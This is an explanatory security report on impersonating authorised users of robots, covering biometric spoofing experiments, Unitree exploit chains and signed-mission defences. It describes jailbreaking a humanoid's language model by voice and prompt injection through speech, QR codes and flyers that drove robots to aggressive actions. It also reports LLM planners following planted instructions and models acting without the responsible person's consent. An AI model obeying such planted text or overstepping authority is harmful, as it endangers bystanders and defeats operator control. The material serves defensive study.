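The percentages count samples, not whole attempts, so they don't show how often the imitators would have gained control of the arm. If each of the three samples in a run had an independent 26.3% chance of passing, all three would pass in 1.8% of runs and at least one in 60%. A robot that required all three to pass would keep out most imitators, but if it wrongly rejected 8.2% of the real user's samples, it would also reject 23% of that user's runs. One person's samples probably resemble each other, so an imitator would get all three accepted more than 1.8% of the time.

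The experiment may also have made the attackers' task harder in one respect, because the classifiers learned to recognise impostors from the other volunteers' data, probably including the attackers' own, whereas a stranger's habits would be new to the system. According to the thesis, unlimited practice would raise the acceptance rates, and skilled attackers might do better by practising on measurements the feedback left out. However, a real control system might use a joystick that pushes back against the hand, which could reveal more about its user than a mouse does.

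Almohamade had also planned to test shoulder surfing on a physical arm, using a system that recognises people by the forces they apply when guiding the arm by hand. Covid-19 restrictions prevented the imitation tests, so the 30 participants served only as zero-effort impostors for one another, meaning that they did not try to imitate anyone. The best equal error rate was 0.47%. In the same test, the system attributed about 7% of tasks to the wrong person, but its false acceptance rate was only 0.24% because the calculation divides each person's misidentified tasks among 29 possible wrong users.

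### Forged data from a glove

Averages hide even more in the thesis's other attack experiment. It used existing recordings of 13 people who wore a glove with pressure and bend sensors while they drove screws, untied a knot and carried weights. The recordings involved no robot, and the glove stood in for the sensors of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a worker wears. In ordinary tests, the system had an equal error rate of 0.08% when given a whole task of about 90 seconds, and 1.8% when given 15-second pieces.

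Almohamade then generated forgeries that imitated a typical person, without using the victim's data. For each sensor, a program sorted the other 12 people's readings into ranges and picked a random value from the three ranges with the most readings. The program made 30 forgeries for each victim and repeated the attack with 50, 150, 250, 350 or 450 ranges.

The whole-task system accepted these shares of the forgeries:

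| Victim | 50 ranges | 150 | 250 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 2 | 28% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| User 4 | 17% | 63% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| User 6 | 45% | 29% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| User 7 | 34% | 14% | 0% | 14% | 17% |
| Each of the other nine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 6.6% | 8.2% | 8.5% |

The risk was uneven: user 4 was in serious danger, but nine people were never at risk. The highest average success rate, 9.54%, hides this difference and makes the system look fairly safe. Even with 250 ranges, where the attack seems weakest and the average is only 6.6%, 76% of the forgeries aimed at user 4 succeeded.

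The average success rates stay in a narrow band mainly because the system is closed-set, so it matches every forgery to one of the 13 users. If an attacker used the same batch of forgeries against every user, the 13 success rates would add up to 100% and average 7.7%, however good or bad the forgeries were. The actual batches differed slightly because each left out its victim's data, but the averages were still close to 7.7%.

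For the same reason, a forgery that failed to pass as its intended victim would have passed as somebody else. The thesis suggests requiring a minimum probability for a match.

A person's risk also depended on how the system divided the data. With 15-second pieces, no more than 7% of the forgeries against user 4 succeeded, but up to 38% succeeded against user 12, who had been completely safe in the whole-task version. Only four people were safe in both versions at every setting. An operator therefore could not assume that a list of vulnerable users would stay correct after a software update.

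Almohamade doubts that anyone could easily carry out this attack. The attacker would have to either persuade the other 12 workers to conspire, or steal their data, or collect readings from outsiders with similar skills. The attacker would also have to feed the forged readings into the software, because they would not come from someone wearing the glove.

### Recognising remote operators

Other researchers have tried to recognise people who control robots remotely. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Behavior-Based User Authentication for Motion-Controlled Robotic Systems*, built a physical arm that follows its operator's movements. They reconstructed the path of the arm's tip from its joint angles and used that path to identify the operator. The abstract reports 95% accuracy "while preventing various impersonation attacks", but gives no success rate for the attacks.

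The accuracy figure can't replace that rate. For example, if 90% of a system's tests involved genuine users, it could reach 95% accuracy by accepting every genuine user and half of the impostors.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*, tested a check that runs throughout a task. They treated movement like speech, with gestures as words and the task as a sentence. For each operator, they built a statistical model of every gesture from that person's recordings alone, so the system needed no examples of impostors. It then examines the last few seconds of movement and chooses the operator i with the largest value of

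log P(recent movement | operator i's gestures)

on the assumption that a single operator made all the gestures in that period.

Ten people used a hand controller to move a virtual ring between pegs. The system identified the right person 79.8% of the time from five seconds of movement and 70.1% of the time from one second. On recordings from the da Vinci surgical robot, its accuracy from one second of movement was higher, at 81–93% depending on the task, but it had only two to seven surgeons to choose from.

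To simulate an impersonation, Yan and colleagues joined the first half of one person's recording to the second half of another's. In the ring task, the system responded to the change after an average of 0.49 seconds when it used one second of movement, and after 2.35 seconds when it used five. The surgical recordings gave similar times, from 0.4 to 3 seconds. Using longer periods of movement made recognition steadier but slowed the response.

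A real intruder would probably take longer to detect. The researchers measured the time until the second person's model fitted the movement better than the first person's, so the system already had a model of the intruder. It would have no model of a stranger, so it would have to detect when the movement had become too unlike the real operator's, and a cautious threshold would take longer to cross.

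Nobody in this test tried to imitate anyone else. Yan and colleagues argue that the test was harder than detecting a real attack, because both people were doing the same harmless task, whereas harmful movements would stand out. That is plausible for an intruder who simply takes over and does damage, but less convincing for one who has practised the operator's style and wants to remain unnoticed.

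Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the system could not detect a replay of the real operator's commands if the attacker smoothed the joins between them. People almost never repeat a movement exactly, so the researchers propose, but did not test, an alarm for commands that nearly duplicate earlier ones. An attacker with many recordings might avoid the alarm by using each one only once.

Later studies have measured how well other signals tell people apart. In *Haptic-Based User Authentication for Tele-robotic System* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues identified 15 people across seven tasks with over 90% accuracy, using the forces that operators feel through the controls. In *Authenticated Robotic Teleoperation with Task Recognition* (2026), Stan, Amrani and colleagues used motion sensors and reported an average equal error rate of about 8.89%.

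Robots may be more dangerous imitators than people. Yu, Kizilkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Mimicry Attack on Keystroke-Dynamics User Identification and Authentication System*, used a robot to imitate a person's typing rhythm. A machine can repeat small differences in timing that a person would struggle to copy. If attackers used one to steer a remote robot, the acceptance rates from the maze experiment could be too low.

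### Photographs, videos and a humanoid robot

The best-documented face tests come from a doctoral thesis, *On Effective Human-Robot Interaction based on Recognition and Association*, which appeared online in 2018. Singh (2016) developed two liveness checks for NAO, a small humanoid robot proposed in the thesis as a police assistant.

The first check requires people to open or close their eyes and mouth in a random order. Software detects open eyes by searching where eyes should be, and an open mouth by the colour of the teeth. Singh tried five attacks: an ordinary photograph, one with the eyes cut out, one with the mouth cut out, one with both cut out, and a video. Only the photograph with both cut out passed the check, because the attacker could move their own eyes and mouth behind the holes. The face recogniser then failed to match the altered face to the victim.

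This second defence may be unreliable. In a separate test with photographs of 65 people, the recogniser still matched about a quarter of the images to the right person after facial features were covered. A newer recogniser that can identify nurses in surgical masks might also be better at matching a photograph with holes in it. Singh reports only whether each type of attack worked, not how many attempts were made.

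The second check measures depth. The thesis describes it as using NAO's stereo vision, but the experiment used a pair of webcams ten centimetres apart, so the results may not hold for the robot's own cameras. Software measured how depth changed between the nose and eight other parts of the face, such as the eyes, cheeks and chin. Singh tested the check on 30 samples from real faces and 90 from photographs and a laptop screen.

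Two of the three classification methods accepted none of the 90 fakes. The third, which used the whole depth image instead of the eight measurements, accepted seven (7.8%). Each method rejected two or three of the 30 real samples (7–10%). Singh warns that a bent or crumpled photograph could create false depth. An attacker might also wear the photograph over their own face. The thesis leaves three-dimensional masks for future work.

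### Impersonating a transmitter

*Integrated Identity Protection for Semantic Communications in Embodied IoT Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) studied robots and other machines that receive information by radio, and reported a perfect score against an impersonating device in simulation. Small imperfections in a transmitter's hardware leave traces in its signal, which a receiver can use like a fingerprint.

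Five legitimate transmitters and one attacker sent images to the receiver. The attacker posed as the first transmitter and altered the facial expressions in its images. Both the legitimate and the altered images arrived in good condition, so the receiver could not identify the attacker by image quality. The hardware check accepted all 1,500 legitimate transmissions and rejected all 300 from the attacker. If an image is clear but its source is doubtful, the proposed system asks the sender to authenticate again.

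The attacker faced unusually difficult conditions. The classifier had learned to recognise six transmitters, including the attacker's, whereas a real attacker could bring an unfamiliar device. The signal was also strong, with 100 times the power of the noise (20 decibels), and the researchers assumed that the receiver could correct most of the distortion introduced during transmission.

In a second simulation in the same paper, transmitters adjusted their signals to hide their fingerprints from an eavesdropper, whose accuracy in identifying them fell from 93.5% to 22.33%. The eavesdropper mistook many of the signals for those of one particular transmitter. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to protect privacy. An attacker might use a similar method to resemble a legitimate device, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

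The check adds up the probabilities for all five legitimate transmitters, so it tests whether the sender is one of them, not whether it is the device it claims to be. It also doesn't identify the person using the device. If the visitor picked up Reyes's tablet, the robot would accept the visitor's commands.

### What nobody seems to have tested

The table brings these experiments together. "None added" means that the experiment did not deliberately make sound, light or signals worse.

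| Experiment | Robot or simulation | Trait | What the attacker had | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almohamade, maze | Simulated arm | Mouse movement | Videos, or stolen data with feedback | None added | 12.5–29.2% of samples accepted |
| Almohamade, glove | Recordings without a robot | Hand pressure and bending | Other people's data | None added | Highest average 9.54%; up to 76% for one user |
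| Almohamade, guided arm | Physical arm | Force and twist | Nothing; zero-effort impostors | None added | Best equal error rate 0.47% |
| Huang and colleagues | Physical arm | Arm movement | "Various" attacks | Not specified | 95% accuracy; no attack rate in the abstract |
| Yan and colleagues | Virtual task; recordings from a surgical robot | Movement, plus force in the virtual task | Nothing; spliced recordings | None added | Average response in 0.4–3 seconds |
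| Singh, eye and mouth movements | NAO, according to the thesis | Face | Photographs or video | None added | One of five attacks passed liveness, then failed recognition |
| Singh, depth | Two webcams | Face | Photographs or a screen | None added | 0–7.8% of fakes accepted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation | Radio hardware | A transmitter the classifier knew | Radio noise at 20 decibels | 0 of 300 accepted |

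No experiment played a recorded or cloned voice to a physical robot that checks who is speaking. None clearly had a live imitator copy a user's voice, clothes or walk in front of a robot, though Huang and colleagues may have used live imitators against their robot arm. The abstract doesn't describe the attacks. The maze simulation was the only experiment in which attackers had stolen data about their victims. No experiment compared the same attack in quiet and noisy conditions, or in good and bad light, so none measured whether noise helps an impostor.

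The evidence that these gaps are real is limited. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering 2024 to 2026, found no tests of cloned voices or photographs on physical robots. The searches did not cover news reports or the wider web, where a security company or a hobbyist might describe such a test, and they did not look specifically for live imitators. In a 2022 thesis, Almohamade reported knowing of no earlier imitation attack on behaviour-based authentication between people and robots.

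The review by Surve and colleagues offers some indirect support. To illustrate how someone might impersonate a humanoid's user, they cite an attack on commercial face authentication that projected light patterns computed from ordinary photographs and fooled the depth check 79.4% of the time. They infer that humanoids could be vulnerable too, but cite no robot in that example.

Noisy tests with several trained imitators are probably the least likely to have been missed, because researchers who put in that much work would want to publish it. Tests with photographs could most easily have been missed, since anyone with a face-recognising robot can hold up a picture in a few minutes, and the result might appear only in a video or a product review.

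## Why have such tests been rare?

Impersonation tests on robots have probably been rare because many robots never check who is giving an order, and because attackers can often take over a robot without posing as anyone. Such tests also take more time than most software attacks, and no law or standard clearly requires them. Most of these facts are supported by published evidence, but their role in the shortage is inferred, since no known survey covers why researchers left impostors out. In one case where the reason was recorded, Covid-19 restrictions stopped Almohamade's planned imitation tests on a physical robot arm.

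### Robots that obey anyone

A robot that takes orders from anybody has no authorised user to impersonate. Several recent demonstrations used such robots, mostly made by the Chinese company Unitree. These demonstrations are easy to mistake for impersonation because some begin with a stranger talking to a robot.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot behave aggressively using only what its standard camera and microphone picked up (Antipov, 2026, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*). Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models interpreted the robot's surroundings. When someone spoke certain phrases nearby, the software treated them as part of its context and could choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech. In another demonstration, the robot's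 behaviour changed noticeably after it read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. Antipov's report, from the Russian trade press, gives no number of trials or success rate.

As with the note taped to a door, nobody in these demonstrations posed as the operator. But BT6 describes a type of failure in which the attacker's context replaces the operator as the source of commands, which could give a stranger much the same power as a successful impersonation. If the robot had obeyed only one enrolled voice, the spoken attack might have required a copy of that voice, but the QR code would still have worked.

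The 2025 demonstrations on humanoids were similar. *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the Chaos Communication Congress, describes using a single spoken or typed sentence to get past the restrictions on a Unitree humanoid's built-in language model. The researchers then gained root access, meaning full control of the robot's operating system, and combined this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over robots connected to the internet. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that Qu and Xu also took over a Unitree humanoid by voice at the GEEKCon contest in Shanghai, then used it to infect others. The two demonstrations probably used the same attack or closely related ones, so they are weak evidence that many teams have managed this. Neither account mentions any check on who was speaking, so the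 right words would apparently have worked in any voice.

Printed text can have a similar effect. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a 2026 demonstration in Taiwan by the security company VicOne. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to raise its fists when it saw a picture of a boxer. When they placed a flyer with bold words about combat readiness in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. VicOne had trained the model itself, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often products on sale would fail. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes a university study as the first academic work on such attacks, which use signs and posters.

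These examples show why security researchers could get striking results without impersonating anyone, but not why so few people have tested the robots that do check identity. Surve and colleagues note that the widely used social robot Pepper relies on face recognition, and researchers have spent years teaching other robots to recognise their users.

Such tests may be rare partly because of which robots researchers choose to study. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A hospital robot that checks faces is probably harder for an independent researcher to get, though none of these sources compares the two.

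### Easier ways in

Even if a robot checks faces or voices, an attacker may prefer to bypass the check. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw affecting four Unitree models, including the Go2 and the G1 humanoid. Owners send Wi-Fi details to these robots over Bluetooth. The robots encrypt the exchange, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had already posted online. According to IEEE Spectrum, anyone who encrypted the word "unitree" with those keys became an authenticated user. The attacker could then send a command in place of the network name or password, and the robot would run it with root access.

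*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) summarises the requirements for the attack as being within Bluetooth range and knowing the shared credentials. The attacker passes an authentication check, but not as Reyes or any other particular person, because the check doesn't distinguish between users.

Another flaw would have let an attacker get past even a perfect identity check. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a Go2 control channel with no authentication or authorisation. Someone on the same network could plant code and link it to a button on the robot's controller, so that the code ran when somebody pressed the button. The authorised user would have passed an identity check and could still have run the attacker's code unknowingly.

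Olivier Laflamme, who helped find that flaw, later spent about three months on the G1. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes the chain he found:

1. A nearby device asks the robot over Bluetooth for an encrypted file containing its secret key. The robot sends it without requiring the device to pair.
2. Unitree's cloud service decrypts the file for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owns the robot.
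3. With the key, the attacker can change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and force it onto a network the attacker controls.
4. An oversized message then overwrites part of the robot's memory and makes it run the attacker's command with root access.

Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, confirms in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) that the Bluetooth attack needed no pairing or credentials on firmware up to version 1.5.2. Unitree has since added the missing ownership check. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the company also released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked the fix himself.

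A Bluetooth attack would have clear advantages for the visitor in the hospital corridor. She would still need to be near the robot, but she would not need a recording of Reyes, and the noise of trolleys and alarms would not matter. If the attack worked, she would control the whole robot, whereas passing as Reyes would give her only his permissions.

It would also demand more skill, at least the first time. Finding a new flaw can take an expert months, while almost anybody can play a recording from a phone. Published attack code reduces the skill needed, but an opportunistic thief might still try the phone first. Whether an easier route exists therefore depends on the attacker, and easier routes explain the choices of professional security researchers better than those of a visitor.

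Such routes are common in a new database of publicly disclosed flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the database's 255 robot-specific records (65.5%) describe flaws that attackers could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The database cannot show that impersonation is harder or less common, because it contains only flaws that somebody looked for and disclosed. If nobody had tested whether a robot could be fooled by a photograph of its user, for example, the database would not include that flaw.

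Fixing software flaws could also make impersonation more attractive. If the visitor could take over the robot in an afternoon with published code, or spend two days getting a good recording of Reyes, she would choose the code. But a software update might make the takeover last three months. The recording would still take two days, so it would become the faster option.

That shift is incomplete, as only 127 of the 255 robot records had confirmed evidence of a fix. AI could speed up the shift or slow it down, because the same tools help both attackers and manufacturers. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical software bugs without hints. If manufacturers use such tools well, impersonation could become one of the easier attacks left, and tests that seemed unimportant in 2025 would become more urgent.

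### What each field measures

Robotics researchers usually want to know whether a robot recognises the people it is supposed to serve. Farhadipour and colleagues, for example, tested only enrolled people. Adding impostors would have required a way to reject them and a second set of results, which would probably have looked worse. The extra work and the prospect of worse results probably discourage such tests, but no robotics paper in this report gives either as a reason.

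Biometrics researchers do study attackers, though often on systems that are easier to test repeatedly than a robot. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) is a good example. Its attacker sends a speech signal to a verification interface, claims to be a particular user and receives a score. Even when the screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected", the service behind it often transmits the score as well. The attacker uses the scores to improve the forgery, and succeeds when

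distance(F(v), t) < τ

where v is the forged speech, F turns it into a list of numbers, t is the victim's template and τ is the threshold.

A robot in a corridor receives something different. Its condition is closer to

distance(F(room(v) + noise), t) < τ

where "room" stands for the combined effect of the loudspeaker, the air, the walls and the robot's microphone. An attacker can send the same file to an online interface thousands of times and expect almost the same score each time. In the corridor, the score would change whenever someone pushed a trolley past. The robot might also give no score, leaving the attacker with much less to learn from.

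The fields partly overlap. The replay tests by Gong and colleagues and the mask tests by Ramachandra and colleagues needed much of the equipment and many of the volunteers a robot test would need. But these researchers were studying smart speakers and camera glasses, so a robot would have added cost without helping to answer their questions.

### Two lists of threats

Security reviews help researchers decide which attacks deserve attention, and two recent reviews give little space to impersonating a robot's user. In one, Surve and colleagues collected 39 attacks relevant to humanoids from 89 studies. In the other, Elsayed compared the risks to assistive robots with those to virtual assistants such as Alexa.

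| Threat | Surve and colleagues, 2025 | Elsayed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of a user's command | Not among the 39 attacks | Listed for virtual assistants only |
| Cloned voice of a user | Not among the 39 attacks | Not listed separately |
| Copied face or clothes | Part of one entry, based on tests without robots | Not listed separately |
| Forged messages between parts of the robot | Several entries | Listed for robots |

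Some entries in the review by Surve and colleagues sound closer to impersonating a user than they are. "Participant impersonation" means one piece of software posing as another. "Synthetic or hidden audio" refers to commands concealed in music, which may work without resembling anyone's voice. One defence has "speaker authentication" in its title, but the method in the study it cites cancels inaudible ultrasonic commands and does not check who is speaking. The entry on social engineering covers robots that manipulate people, including a Pepper robot that followed staff into secure areas.

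Surve and colleagues call security between people and robots the "most underdeveloped domain" in the literature. About a third of the studies they reviewed dealt instead with the software that carries messages inside robots. Their search may have missed some relevant work because it paired humanoid, social or service robots with general words such as "security" and "attack", and left out industrial automation without humanoid features. It would probably have missed Almohamade's experiment with a simulated industrial arm.

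Elsayed rates both the likelihood and the impact of replay attacks as low for robots, but rates the likelihood as high and the impact as medium for virtual assistants. The framework associates virtual assistants with voice commands, and robots with sensors, cameras and physical movement. That division may explain the low ratings, but it fits talking robots poorly. Playing a recording to make a hospital robot open its drawer could have a greater impact than most commands to a smart speaker. The ratings are qualitative judgements, and Elsayed recommends testing the framework with experiments.

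The scoring method used by Surve and colleagues could also keep untested attacks near the bottom of the list. It defines

severity = likelihood × impact

and bases likelihood partly on historical records of software flaws, along with threat intelligence and expert opinion. Suppose two attacks each have an impact of 0.8. If a well-recorded Bluetooth attack has a likelihood of 0.8 and an untested impersonation attack gets 0.1 because it has no history, their severities are 0.64 and 0.08. The method weights a robot's defences by severity, so protection against the Bluetooth attack would count eight times as much. An attack missing from the list would not count at all.

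Both reviews appeared after most of the experiments in this report, so they cannot have caused the earlier shortage. They are more useful as evidence of what researchers had been studying. They could still prolong the shortage if people planning new tests treat a low rating as a measurement of risk.

### Time, money and consent

One successful software attack is enough to show that a flaw exists. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) recounts how he and another researcher shared the cost of a Go2, bought a $400 controller, and spent seven days attacking the robot in the other researcher's home. The G1 work took longer and used a robot that cost about $20,000, but Unitree paid a $5,000 reward for the two sets of flaws.

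An impersonation test has to measure how often an attack works, which takes many attempts. Almohamade's 16 imitators made 384 attacks without any added noise. Repeating all of them on a physical robot for each combination of three noise levels and two kinds of light would require 2,304 attacks. At two minutes each, that is about 77 hours of robot time, or nearly five hours per imitator, excluding recruitment, enrolment and breakdowns.

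Researchers also need to control the noise carefully. The noise in a real hospital corridor keeps changing, so they would have to play the same recorded noise at the same level for each attempt. Adding noise to the recordings afterwards, as Okitani and Hagiwara did with their kitchen sounds, is easier but misses some effects. For example, people raise their voices and speak differently in noisy places, so a recording of Reyes made in a quiet office would not capture how he would speak in the corridor.

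These costs are a good explanation for the lack of large trials in noise, but a poor one for the lack of quick tests with a printed photograph.

Consent is another obstacle because a realistic test needs a real person to copy. The volunteer playing Reyes would have to let others clone his voice or make a mask of his face, and somebody could misuse the copy later. EU data protection law also gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. But Almohamade's participants agreed to let others study videos of them at work and practise with their movement data, and researchers have cloned voices from public collections. Getting consent probably makes tests slower and more expensive without preventing them. It would be harder in a working hospital, where the robot would also record patients and passers-by.

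Weak rewards may deter researchers as much as costs do. Researchers who find a software flaw can earn a bounty, an official number for the flaw and a conference talk. It's less clear what they would receive for showing that a robot accepts, say, 20% of recordings in a noisy corridor. The manufacturer could call this a known limit of voice recognition, and the best fix might be a new design rather than a software update. This explanation is inferred from how companies reward reports of software flaws, and no manufacturer is known to have refused a bounty for an impersonation result.

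Manufacturers have also faced little pressure from real incidents. Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids when they wrote their review. That is only weak evidence that impersonation doesn't happen, because a robot that mistakes the visitor for Reyes will record the visitor's request as an ordinary one from Reyes.

### What the rules require

Robot safety standards have traditionally focused on preventing injury. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where poor security could affect safety. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, for personal care robots, mainly covers physical hazards such as collisions. Neither standard appears to require a test in which people pose as authorised users.

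The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by others that could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer might therefore have to consider an impostor who could order a heavy robot arm to move near a worker. The hospital drawer case is less clear, because the regulation addresses injury and damage to health, and the immediate result of the visitor succeeding would be theft. The regulation does not specifically require an impersonation test in either case.

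The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with digital components sold in the EU, comes closer. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. From 11 December 2027, when most of their other duties begin, they will also have to protect products against unauthorised access, for example through authentication, and test security regularly. A manufacturer whose robot relies on voice recognition could reasonably conclude that it needs to test the robot with recorded and cloned voices. But the Act leaves that decision to the manufacturer's own risk assessment and sets no limit on how many impostors a robot may accept.

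The Act sets stricter requirements for some identity products. It classes biometric readers as "important", so a manufacturer that does not follow recognised standards needs an outside assessment. But putting such a reader in a robot does not by itself subject the whole robot to that stricter procedure.

The lack of a legal duty helps explain why manufacturers may not have run these tests, but university researchers never needed a legal duty to run them. The new laws may increase testing more than they increase published evidence, because manufacturers don't have to publish their test results. They must only keep them in technical files that authorities can ask to see.

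## Would keys or signed commands remove the problem?

Keys and signed commands would remove much of the problem. If the robot opens its drawer only for Reyes's badge or phone, a perfect copy of his voice is useless on its own. But someone else can carry the badge, and a signed order doesn't show who is standing at the drawer when the robot arrives.

The best argument against testing recognition at all is still that a robot could use Reyes's voice and face only for convenience, such as greeting him by name, and require a key for anything important. A visitor who impersonated him would then gain only those conveniences. Some hospitals already use keys. Nurses open the drawers of the Moxi delivery robot by holding a badge to a detector, according to Medical Xpress (2022), and two of these robots made about 1,800 deliveries a month at one hospital. Aethon's robot requires a PIN and a fingerprint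 and logs every stop, though hospitals can turn off its chain-of-custody feature.

### How a key works

With a passkey, one of the methods that Mattukat and Lichter (2026), in *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, describe, Reyes's phone creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the robot the public one. When he wants the drawer open, the robot sends a new random message r, and the phone returns a digital signature:

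s = sign(private key, r)

The robot uses the public key to check that s matches r. Recording this exchange would not help the visitor, because the robot sends a different r next time. The alarms in the corridor don't affect the check. If radio interference damages the reply, the check fails and the phone tries again. A signature is either valid or invalid, so the hospital has no threshold to loosen when staff complain.

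The visitor could still relay messages between the robot and Reyes's phone. She stands at the robot with one radio while an accomplice stands near Reyes with another. The reply comes from Reyes's phone, so its signature is valid. NIST warns about relay attacks on wireless keys and requires the key to be physically close, but its limit is 240 metres, the maximum range it expects of Bluetooth. A robot with the same limit might accept a phone at the other end of the hospital. Making Reyes press a button for each request is a better defence, provided he reads the request first.

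### Signing the whole mission

A signature can also protect an order from changes after Reyes or a colleague has given it. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, designed such a system for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. It works as follows:

1. The operator asks for a task in ordinary words. Software turns the request into a structured mission, which names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, places and numerical limits, along with an expiry time. If an important detail is unclear, the software asks.
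2. The operator confirms the mission and signs it with a private key. The mission includes a one-time number, so nobody can use it again after the robot has finished.
3. The language model proposes an action. Other software puts the proposal into a standard form and labels where each detail came from, such as the operator, the camera or overheard speech.
4. A fixed program, with no language model in it, checks the signature and compares the action with every term of the mission. One mismatch is enough for rejection.
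5. A separate check judges whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both checks accept.

Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot that must take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, it sees a notice saying the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a safety check would allow it. The mission check rejects the change because text the camera sees cannot alter a signed destination. If the station really has closed, the operator must sign a new mission.

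To test the system, the researchers planted such instructions in the input that two language models read while planning. Some instructions were fixed, and another model wrote the rest, adjusting them after seeing the planner's replies.

| Planner | Planted text | Planner followed it | Mission check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adjusted | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
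| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adjusted | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Both | All | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The perfect score mainly shows that the program worked as designed. Chepuri and Srivastava counted a planner as following the text only if its action broke a term of the mission, and the program checks for exactly that. The rate at which the planners followed the text is more informative. It varied from 18% to 83%, although both planners are small, older models. In a separate test, a safety check alone let through all 11 unauthorised actions that the researchers had written to be physically safe. The full system stopped all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

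The check can only enforce what the mission contains. In an early run, the robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, so the check accepted an unwanted return. After the researchers added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

In each of the 240 trials, a real operator signed the mission and the attack then tried to alter it, so no trial involved a false user. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude stolen keys and malicious operators from their security proofs, and they have not yet run the system in a full simulator or on a robot.

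In the hospital, a pharmacist might sign a mission to carry one package to Reyes's ward by 14:30 and open the drawer only there. If the visitor plays a recording of Reyes in the corridor, the robot refuses to open the drawer because it has not reached the ward. But once it arrives, the robot, package, place and time all match no matter who is standing there, because the mission has no separate field for the recipient. The hospital could also require Reyes to present his badge, but the drawer would then be only as secure as the badge.

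### When the key is in the wrong hands

A badge shows only that someone has it. Mattukat and Lichter recommend combining smart cards with a PIN in high-security settings, because anyone who finds a lost card can otherwise try to use it. A PIN would stop a visitor who picked up Reyes's badge from a desk, but Reyes could tell a colleague the PIN when he lends her the badge.

Hospital staff leave cards behind and share access. *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer*, a hospital study, reports that 20% of unoccupied computers still had a smartcard attached. In interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most hospital staff denied sharing login details, but five members of the support team said it happened. Interviewees said staff did this because they lacked time or a free computer. A busy nurse at a robot's drawer would have similar reasons.

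An unlocked phone doesn't necessarily give the visitor access. NIST requires people to enter their PIN or scan their biometric again to use a key, even if they have just unlocked the phone that holds it. NIST lets organisations relax this rule on phones they manage if the phones lock quickly when idle. A hospital that relaxed the rule would save Reyes some time, but anyone who picked up his phone before it locked could approve a request.

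Somebody else can also take over after a proper login. The closest parallel to the robot's drawer is an automated dispensing cabinet, which releases medicines to nurses who have logged in. In a survey reported in *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 49 of 52 operating-room nurses (94%) agreed that nurses in their unit took medicines every day while someone else was logged in, as did 14 of 29 intensive-care nurses. At two small Swedish hospitals described in *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine*, staff left a patient registration system logged in for everyone to use. These were colleagues trying to get their work done, but a visitor in borrowed scrubs could exploit the same habit. If Reyes opened the drawer with his valid badge and then ran to an emergency, someone else could take what was inside.

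### When Reyes changes his mind aloud

Suppose Reyes sees the robot leaving and calls out that the medicine should go to another ward. AuthGuard-R treats overheard speech as untrusted by default, so somebody would have to sign a new mission. This stops an attacker with a cloned voice, but it also means Reyes must put down what he is carrying and find his phone. If the hospital accepts spoken changes to save him the trouble, an attacker could again use a cloned voice to redirect the robot.

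Even when nobody is forging anything, software can also misjudge who may change an order. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave voice assistants synthetic conversations in which one person asked for something that another person had the right to decide. The assistant had to act if the second person had agreed, refuse if they had objected, and check with them if they were undecided. The best of 15 configurations handled 86.5% of the English cases correctly.

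When the person in charge had expressed no view, open-weight models went ahead anyway in 28.6% of cases, and in 33.3% when given a transcript that named every speaker. Better voice recognition would not have corrected these errors, because the models had the right names and still treated silence as consent. A fixed permission check suits this decision better than a language model does.

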